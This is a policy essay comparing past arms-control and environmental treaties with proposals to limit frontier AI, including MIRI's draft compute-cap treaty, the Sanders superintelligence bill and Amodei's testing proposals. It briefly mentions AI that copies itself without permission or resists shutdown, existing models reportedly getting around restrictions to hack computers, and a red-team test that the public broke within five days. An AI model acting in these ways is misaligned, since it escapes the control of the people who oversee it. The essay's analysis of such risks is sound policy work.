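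An inspector can measure a tank of chlorine but cannot see what its owner intends to do with it. The chemical convention therefore also lists specific chemicals, so that companies know what to declare and inspectors know where to look, while the general criterion determines what is illegal. Quantity can also indicate intent, since a small laboratory has no legitimate use for a tonne of nerve agent.

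A similar rule for generative AI would let an engineer use a model to find flaws in software and forbid someone else from using the same model for an attack. It would also cover future models without amendment. But quantity would be a poor guide to purpose, because one copy of a model can serve both purposes thousands of times a day. The rule would also not prevent accidents, because a company could lose control of a superintelligence while pursuing a peaceful purpose, such as a cure for cancer. Preventing that requires restricting the technology itself, as Baruch tried to do.

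### Nuclear weapons after Baruch

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and pushed them to work together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty is openly unequal. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to make or acquire nuclear weapons and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology, under safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

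President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that dozens of countries could build a bomb but none has done so while under the treaty's safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea used the treaty's exit clause in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

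Several members tried to cheat, and Iraq came close to succeeding. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a weapon. Before the war, inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. The agency then began looking for hidden sites, and in 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Even so, the agency largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

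The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so other countries have to impose sanctions or use force. Israel and then the United States used force against Iran in June 2025, shortly after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Critics conclude that the NPT is worthless and was signed mainly by countries that never wanted a bomb. But *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) points out that most states have given up nuclear weapons by law, even though doing so is risky for every state because none can predict what threats it will face.

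### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, armies could have equipped soldiers with portable lasers that permanently destroyed eyesight. The United States was developing such weapons, and in 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one. The Red Cross campaigned against them, arguing that they would cause incurable blindness for little military gain. In October 1995, states adopted a protocol that forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have since joined it.

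The protocol does not restrict research or production, and it allows lasers that temporarily dazzle people, guide bombs or destroy sensors, even if they occasionally blind someone. It also provides for no inspections. Nevertheless, no army seems to have adopted blinding lasers for general use. The Pentagon had renounced them a month before the protocol was adopted, which suggests that the negotiations themselves changed policy.

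The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest case of states banning a weapon before it spread, and people who want early limits on AI often cite it. But states gave up little, because soldiers already had rifles and no large industry depended on selling these lasers. The case supports the idea that governments can agree in advance to ban a specific, repugnant use, but it is weak evidence about whether they would give up a technology they badly wanted.

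### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were valuable commercial products used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but scientists found that they damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, two years after researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It initially required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, members agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them switch.

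Members of the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later stopped exporting to them too. A country that stayed out to protect its industry would therefore lose its customers in member countries and, eventually, its supplies from them. Every country has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 98 per cent of the substances the protocol controls.

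Governments report their own production and consumption, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. After Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, emissions fell again.

Some of the substitutes were not ready when governments signed. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped working on them in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed when that changed. The deadlines guaranteed buyers for the substitutes. An AI agreement might similarly create demand for safer designs, though nobody knows whether an equally useful safe design exists. Chemists replacing a refrigerant at least knew what the replacement had to do and which property made the original harmful.

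### Do treaties work?

A few famous treaties may be a misleading sample. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of treaty effects, which pools the results of many earlier studies, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 gave enough detail for the statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

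Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

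Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design feature associated with better results. In this study, an enforcement mechanism lets a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, possibly because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

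Trade treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives a likely reason: members exchange concessions, so each has something to lose if the others stop cooperating. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, since one government gains little when another treats its own citizens better. Disarmament treaties fall in between. Each member cares whether the others comply, because one violator can endanger them all, so these treaties need independent inspection.

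An average of zero across environmental treaties is compatible with one great success among many failures. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour, Hoffman's team converted every estimate into a Z-statistic, which is roughly the estimate divided by a measure of its uncertainty. A high value means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect was large, because a study with more data will produce a higher value from the same effect. The effect of a treaty that every country has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol, is also hard to measure because there are no non-member countries left for comparison.

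Selection bias is a more serious problem. Governments may join treaties whose terms they would have followed anyway, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. Selection bias could also explain the result on enforcement, since governments are more willing to accept penalties for breaking a promise they intend to keep. But negotiators may save their strictest treaties for the hardest problems, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is. Poirier and Hoffman warn that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That is reasonable, but their data cannot show that adding penalties to a given treaty would make it work.

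The team also found that treaties had their largest effects around signing, smaller ones after ratification and none after entry into force. Poirier thinks that negotiation itself changes behaviour by bringing officials, campaigners and journalists together. The decision on blinding lasers fits this explanation. But the same pattern could appear if governments tend to sign once they have already decided to change.

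Researchers have examined this problem most closely for the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It describes two hypothetical countries, one that joined because it never wanted a bomb and another that wanted one but joined under pressure from its allies. The treaty restrained only the second, but both appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and both have reason to say they never wanted any.

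Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. An unmeasured difference, such as a secret wish for a bomb, could still account for some of this gap, but it would have to be very large to reverse the result. CSIS regards this as the most credible estimate so far, but not as proof.

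A treaty that attracts mostly willing countries may still restrain them later, when a new government comes to power or a new threat appears. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that treaties in general can both select for countries already willing to comply and constrain them once they join. An AI treaty would be worth having if it kept cautious governments cautious, but it would not be enough if the one government determined to build superintelligence stayed out.

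### Technologies that nobody built

Treaties are only part of the history of restraint. Maas, who argued in Verfassungsblog for taking restraint seriously, has collected examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust.

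Few people remember these projects, and Maas suspects that many more cases left no public record at all.

Maas's collection had reached about 160 candidates when he described it in an online comment, but he said that many still needed much more analysis. It also has its own bias. Because he was looking for restraint, the list cannot be used to estimate how often people resist a tempting technology, which would also require counting the cases in which they gave in. The nuclear programmes come closest to a fair test, since historians have tried to count both the successes and the failures.

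Some of the other cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He includes Japan's 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, although the shoguns restricted guns more than they abolished them, and many villagers kept them to protect crops. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year AI effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, but it did not do so out of fear that AI would succeed.

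*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts only cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of risks to other people or ethical objections. By 2023, the group had investigated only three cases and listed eleven more as plausible. The three are nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Public opposition, scientists' disapproval and ethics committees were the main reasons for restraint, so a valuable technology can stall without a global treaty. Restraint can also do harm. AI Impacts estimates that reluctance to run such vaccine trials led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic.

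### Which conditions AI meets

The successful agreements had several advantages, though none had all of them. Limits on frontier AI research have some of these advantages, and bans on harmful uses have others.

| Condition | Where it helped | Limits on frontier AI research | Bans on harmful uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members give up little | Blinding lasers, and CFCs once substitutes existed | No, since greater capability is what customers and armies want | Often, since most governments and companies do not need the banned use |
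| Others can detect a breach | Nuclear material, CFCs in the air | Partly, because the largest training runs need huge data centres | Seldom before the harm |
| Few suppliers of an essential input | Bomb-grade material, CFC factories | Yes, for the most advanced chips | No, once capable open-weight models are public |
| Outsiders lose trade or technology | Montreal Protocol, NPT | Possible, through access to chips | Difficult, since criminals do not sign treaties |
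| People have seen the harm | Gas attacks, Hiroshima, the ozone hole | Not for the loss of control that most worries supporters | Yes, for fraud and cyberattacks |

Bans on misuse look easier to agree on but harder to enforce. Limits on research should be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but the countries that sign would have to give up far more. The NPT let countries give up the bomb and keep nuclear power. A limit on frontier AI could not separate civilian from military uses as cleanly, since the same model may write software, design drugs and guide weapons.

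Zaidi and Dafoe add several reasons for caution about the nuclear comparison. States paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI and already sell it around the world. AI's dangers are also harder to picture than a ruined city. Some differences are more encouraging, since today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and their economic systems are less incompatible.

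The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be when a country can safely stop seeking more. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more of them add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to give up further gains for as long as the limit lasted, and trust their rivals to do the same.

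## What agreements to limit AI research would forbid

Several people have tried to specify what governments would give up. The most detailed attempt is MIRI's draft treaty, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call its numbers best guesses and concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist. The draft still merits close study because many of the hard choices become clear only when someone has to pick a number.

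### Training runs

The draft sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use.

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run beforehand and may monitor it |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Forbidden, including for models that predate the agreement |

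For a training run in the middle band, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer would have to show them all of its code and training data and use only methods from an approved list. These rules would apply in every member country, so a French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both the United States and China.

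Many existing models exceed the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4x10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5x10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

They set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the computation used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. They do not claim that danger begins there, because nobody knows where it begins. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The limit is closer to the computation used for DeepSeek's models than to that used for the largest American ones, since Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. A treaty can set a limit below what its members already have, as the Washington Naval Treaty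 of 1922 did when it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The ban applies only to new training, partly because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so companies could keep running their existing models. They could not improve these models much, because the draft counts any further training as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP.

Leaving existing models in use looked safer in August 2025 than it does now. Scher and colleagues reasoned that models then could do little to advance AI research by themselves. They warned that once models could do more, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how companies train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed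 most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A treaty signed today on the 2025 terms would still allow people to use those models.

### Chips

The draft also restricts hardware, because a limit on training would achieve little if people could train models in secret. Governments would have to put any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip) in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect very few private owners. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

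The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running continuously need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the middle band, but an illegal run would be impractically slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so counting its chips once a year would achieve little. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing at all times.

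The draft also puts chip factories under monitoring. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, this gives outsiders a reason to join.

### Why the draft bans research too

Article VIII of the draft restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for spreading a training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. A technical body would decide which of this work could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and set penalties severe enough to deter them.

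Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would be exempt as long as it did not advance general abilities. The technical body could also authorise training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include the ban because better algorithms would otherwise let AI keep improving despite the limit on computation.

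Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, a rate that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Ho and others. After five years it has fallen by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A run of 10^24 FLOP then achieves what would have taken about 2.4x10^26 FLOP at the start, roughly half the computation behind Grok 4, without exceeding the limit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a newer range of twofold to sixfold. Threefold is towards the lower end of that range, and the difference compounds over time.

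| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP achieves after five years | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what Grok 4's training run did |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.2x10^25 FLOP at the start | 9 years |
| Threefold | 2.4x10^26 FLOP at the start | 5.7 years |
| Sixfold | 7.8x10^27 FLOP at the start | 3.5 years |

If AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR's estimate suggests, past rates may be too low. But METR measured how quickly models improved on tasks, not how much computation a given capability requires, so its doubling cannot go directly into the first column.

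Governments could try to compensate by lowering the threshold. At the threefold rate, they would have to reduce it from 10^24 to about 4x10^21 FLOP over five years to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in three days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters and, eventually, home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

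Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach unlike current machine learning that needs few specialised chips, in which case controlling chips would not help much.

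The transformer also illustrates why the exceptions would be hard to administer. Google researchers presented it in 2017 mainly as a better method for machine translation. An official applying the draft's rules that year could reasonably have approved it as research on a particular application, and so allowed one of the most important advances towards general-purpose AI.

A compute threshold without a research ban therefore gains some years, and the table shows roughly how many. A successful research ban would make the limit last longer, but it would be much harder to police, because a few people with ordinary equipment can do some of the forbidden work. It also would not undo what researchers learned before governments signed. At the threefold rate, every year of negotiation makes the same 10^24 limit three times as permissive.

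### Who would decide and who would enforce

An executive council would run the agreement by consensus. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. Other powerful countries might join the council later, and the remaining parties to the agreement would have no vote on it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten a threshold or widen the research ban, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

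Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI, and two governments can act faster than 190. But it is much less equal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it brings back the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. A short-notice inspection needs the council's approval, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft is meant to get around this by having each of the two run its own intelligence effort and by letting members act on what they find.

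Members would normally begin enforcement with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft's two-member council would review each attack, though it would presumably struggle to condemn one by either of its members.

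Members could also use these measures against countries that never joined. The draft justifies this as self-defence, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that did not share this belief would regard the bombing of its data centre as an act of war. Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against threats of this size anyway, so clear rules about when they may do so should make war less likely. That is plausible between members, who would know what the rules forbade, but much less so for a country outside the agreement.

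### An earlier compute cap

Two years before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture published a shorter one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It proposes the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, governments would regulate developers, for example by requiring risk assessments, security measures and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it takes.

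Miotti's text is milder in most respects. It doesn't restrict research into algorithms or authorise attacks. Governments would instead meet at least once a year to review the limit, on the understanding that it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto, and negotiate later to set up an enforcement agency.

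Miotti's treaty is harsher in one respect. It would forbid countries to possess or use systems above the limit as well as to develop them, with no exception for those that already exist. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by regulating training, which is probably wise, because a government can more easily stop a company's next project than take away a product that millions of people use.

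The treaty would also come into force once any two countries had ratified it. A small group of countries could start without waiting for the great powers, but the treaty would restrain very little if neither the United States nor China joined.

### A national ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the US Congress, so it would apply only under American law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in a Congress that had struggled to agree even on weaker rules.

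*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose.

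MIRI's draft relies mainly on a numerical threshold, while the bill goes by what a system can do. The bill's summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Including AI that only matches human performance sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", and "broad range" is vague enough that people could argue over whether systems already on sale qualify.

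Del Schlangen, writing in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects mainly to a further category. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models could do both, so by their own account it would outlaw systems that the leading companies have today. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

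This is a strong objection to the wording. Banning possession of current products is a very different policy from pausing new development, and people who support a pause may not realise that the text also contains the ban. Supporters could answer that the bill's purpose is to stop the leading companies. They could add that, under the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That bill would need to define the term clearly, and Schlangen points out that the existing bill uses it once without defining it.

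### Testing and waiting

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for national legislation requiring tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His proposal would not set a permanent limit on AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published at the time. It would have companies report on their risks at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Each company would also hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from picking the most lenient one, the framework proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

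Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company that has made a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. Terry (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the rules would apply to every frontier company and that Amodei's proposals had met a cool reception outside Anthropic.

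Amodei's delay would apply when AI becomes a serious help in making better AI, which is also the first precursor trait in the Sanders bill. The bill would outlaw such a system, while Amodei would let the company use it after the delay. Because the delay does not depend on FLOP, better algorithms would not weaken it as they weaken a compute threshold. But someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a company could avoid the delay by making many smaller improvements.

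A national delay also gives foreign competitors time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One delay of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of that lead, and two or three in a row might use up all of it. The loss would be smaller in practice, since companies could do other useful work during the delay.

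| Proposal | Kind of law | What it would forbid | Models that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | International treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that advances general-purpose AI | Companies may keep running them |
| Miotti, 2023 | International treaty | Making, holding or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, and any human-level AI | Illegal if above the limit |
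| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | National bill (United States) | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait, with a pause on advanced development | Several would probably be illegal |
| Amodei, 2026 | Proposed national law (United States) | Training that the government judges too risky, and using a much stronger model for AI research too soon | Companies may keep running them |

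### How the limits would end

Governments would find it hard to sign a limit that nobody knows how to lift. Scher and colleagues give their treaty no end date and expect it might last for decades. They suggest governments could lift it once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also first want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to take over development.

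*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich, is partly about how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end. Finke found that none states what conditions would fulfill its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. This omission matters more for a treaty that postpones a technology its members hope to use eventually than for one against germ weapons, which nobody expects to need again.

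Finke assumes a cap on training computation, which governments could raise in steps as the danger receded. A good condition for raising it would track the real risk, and everyone would be able to tell when it had been met, but these aims conflict. With a fixed term, everyone knows when the condition is met, but the date has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the term to end could also spend the last months preparing to race.

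Expert consensus would follow the risk more closely. Governments might appoint a council of scientists and ask it, for example, how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government more worried about unemployment than extinction might reject the council's answer, and few governments would let scientists decide such a question. The council could instead judge a specific technical test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had accepted the first result, they would have relaxed the treaty's limits because of a defence that soon failed.

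Companies with billions of dollars at stake would also work hard to meet whatever condition governments set for lifting the limits, whether or not that made AI safer. Opponents of AI would have an incentive to prevent the condition from being met. If the condition were that no serious AI accidents occur, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one.

Finke recommends postponing the exit conditions because nobody can yet write good ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began by committing countries to research and left binding cuts for later. Because AI moves faster, Finke would instead impose the limits immediately. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose exit conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the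 agreement for two years or let it end.

Finke's plan is easier to sign than a treaty of unlimited duration, but a government that wanted to resume development could easily end the limits by rejecting every proposal and then refusing an extension. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them. Finke's five-year term is also the period used in the worked example, so if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cap would be 243 times as permissive by the time members met to decide its future.

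Both proposals also let a single country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its vital interests, as many arms control treaties do. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the NPT. Finke would include the clause only because he expects that some countries will stay outside the agreement and have a realistic chance of catching up.

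Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on a case in which a country outside the agreement, until then well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the limit before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might keep members bound by the limit while the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites. He assumes that members could neither stop the outsider nor see it coming. If they could, they would not need to leave so quickly.

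Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal because they worry about what a country could do after it leaves. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it would still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. A government might well refuse to sign a treaty that is so hard to leave. But Finke's version does not require a departing country to give up or disable its hardware, so one that gave four months' notice and kept a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

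## What agreements against AI misuse would forbid

A convention against misuse forbids particular acts, such as using a model to make a poison or break into a hospital's computers. Unlike a compute cap, it does not restrict training. It can put duties on the people who use a model, the company that built it, or states. The choice matters because criminals hide from the law, and companies, though easy to find, lose control of a model once they publish it.

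### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The broadest proposal came in September 2025, as a session of the UN General Assembly opened. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the parties agree never to allow. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 people have now signed.

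The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The call itself is not binding, and its signatories don't promise to change their own work. The organisers want a treaty that governments would write into national law, with an international body to check that AI systems comply.

The campaign endorses no specific red lines, but it gives examples. Some concern uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or produce images of child sexual abuse. Others concern what a system can do, and would forbid companies to develop AI that copies itself without permission or that people cannot shut down. This second group restricts research, because a developer could break these rules without anyone using the system to do harm. A government could accept the rules on uses and reject those on development.

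Leaving the red lines undefined made it easier to collect signatures. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and so did PauseAI, which campaigns to halt work like his. The organisers say the same six topics, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and children's safety, came up in every workshop they held. This is weak evidence of wider agreement, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already support having them.

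Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop a framework for managing AI risks and gave them another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Two months earlier, the White House science adviser had told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

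### Biological and chemical weapons

People who use AI to make a toxin weapon already break the law almost everywhere. The biological and chemical weapons conventions forbid states from making one, and in 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw such weapons for private individuals too.

Both conventions define violations by purpose, which leaves a gap for those who help unintentionally. A company that sells a general chatbot has no hostile purpose, even if the chatbot gives a poisoner instructions. NTI (2025), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warned that AI could make it easier to design biological agents with chosen properties. Building these biological agents from an AI design is still difficult, but NTI expects it to keep getting easier, partly because AI agents can increasingly plan experiments and interpret the results.

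Some proteins are toxins, so scientists who use AI to design proteins have tried to guard against misuse themselves. In March 2024, researchers in the field published ten commitments in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, and 186 had signed by April 2025. They promised to test their software for dangers before releasing it, to report worrying research, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazardous sequences. The commitments are voluntary, and each signatory is to carry them out "in ways that are appropriate for them", so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken one.

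The signatories focused on DNA because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, which usually means ordering DNA that encodes it. They did not try to hold back AI itself, according to OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*. They judged that AI's benefits for protein design far outweighed the dangers.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) later proposed restricting the data used to train biological models, with five levels of control. They cite Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it improved at those tasks and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus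 would evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that such data is an important ingredient in a dangerous model.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with a log of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts or escape detection | Users with confirmed identities |
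| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Variants more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural ones | Users screened in advance, in a secure computing environment |

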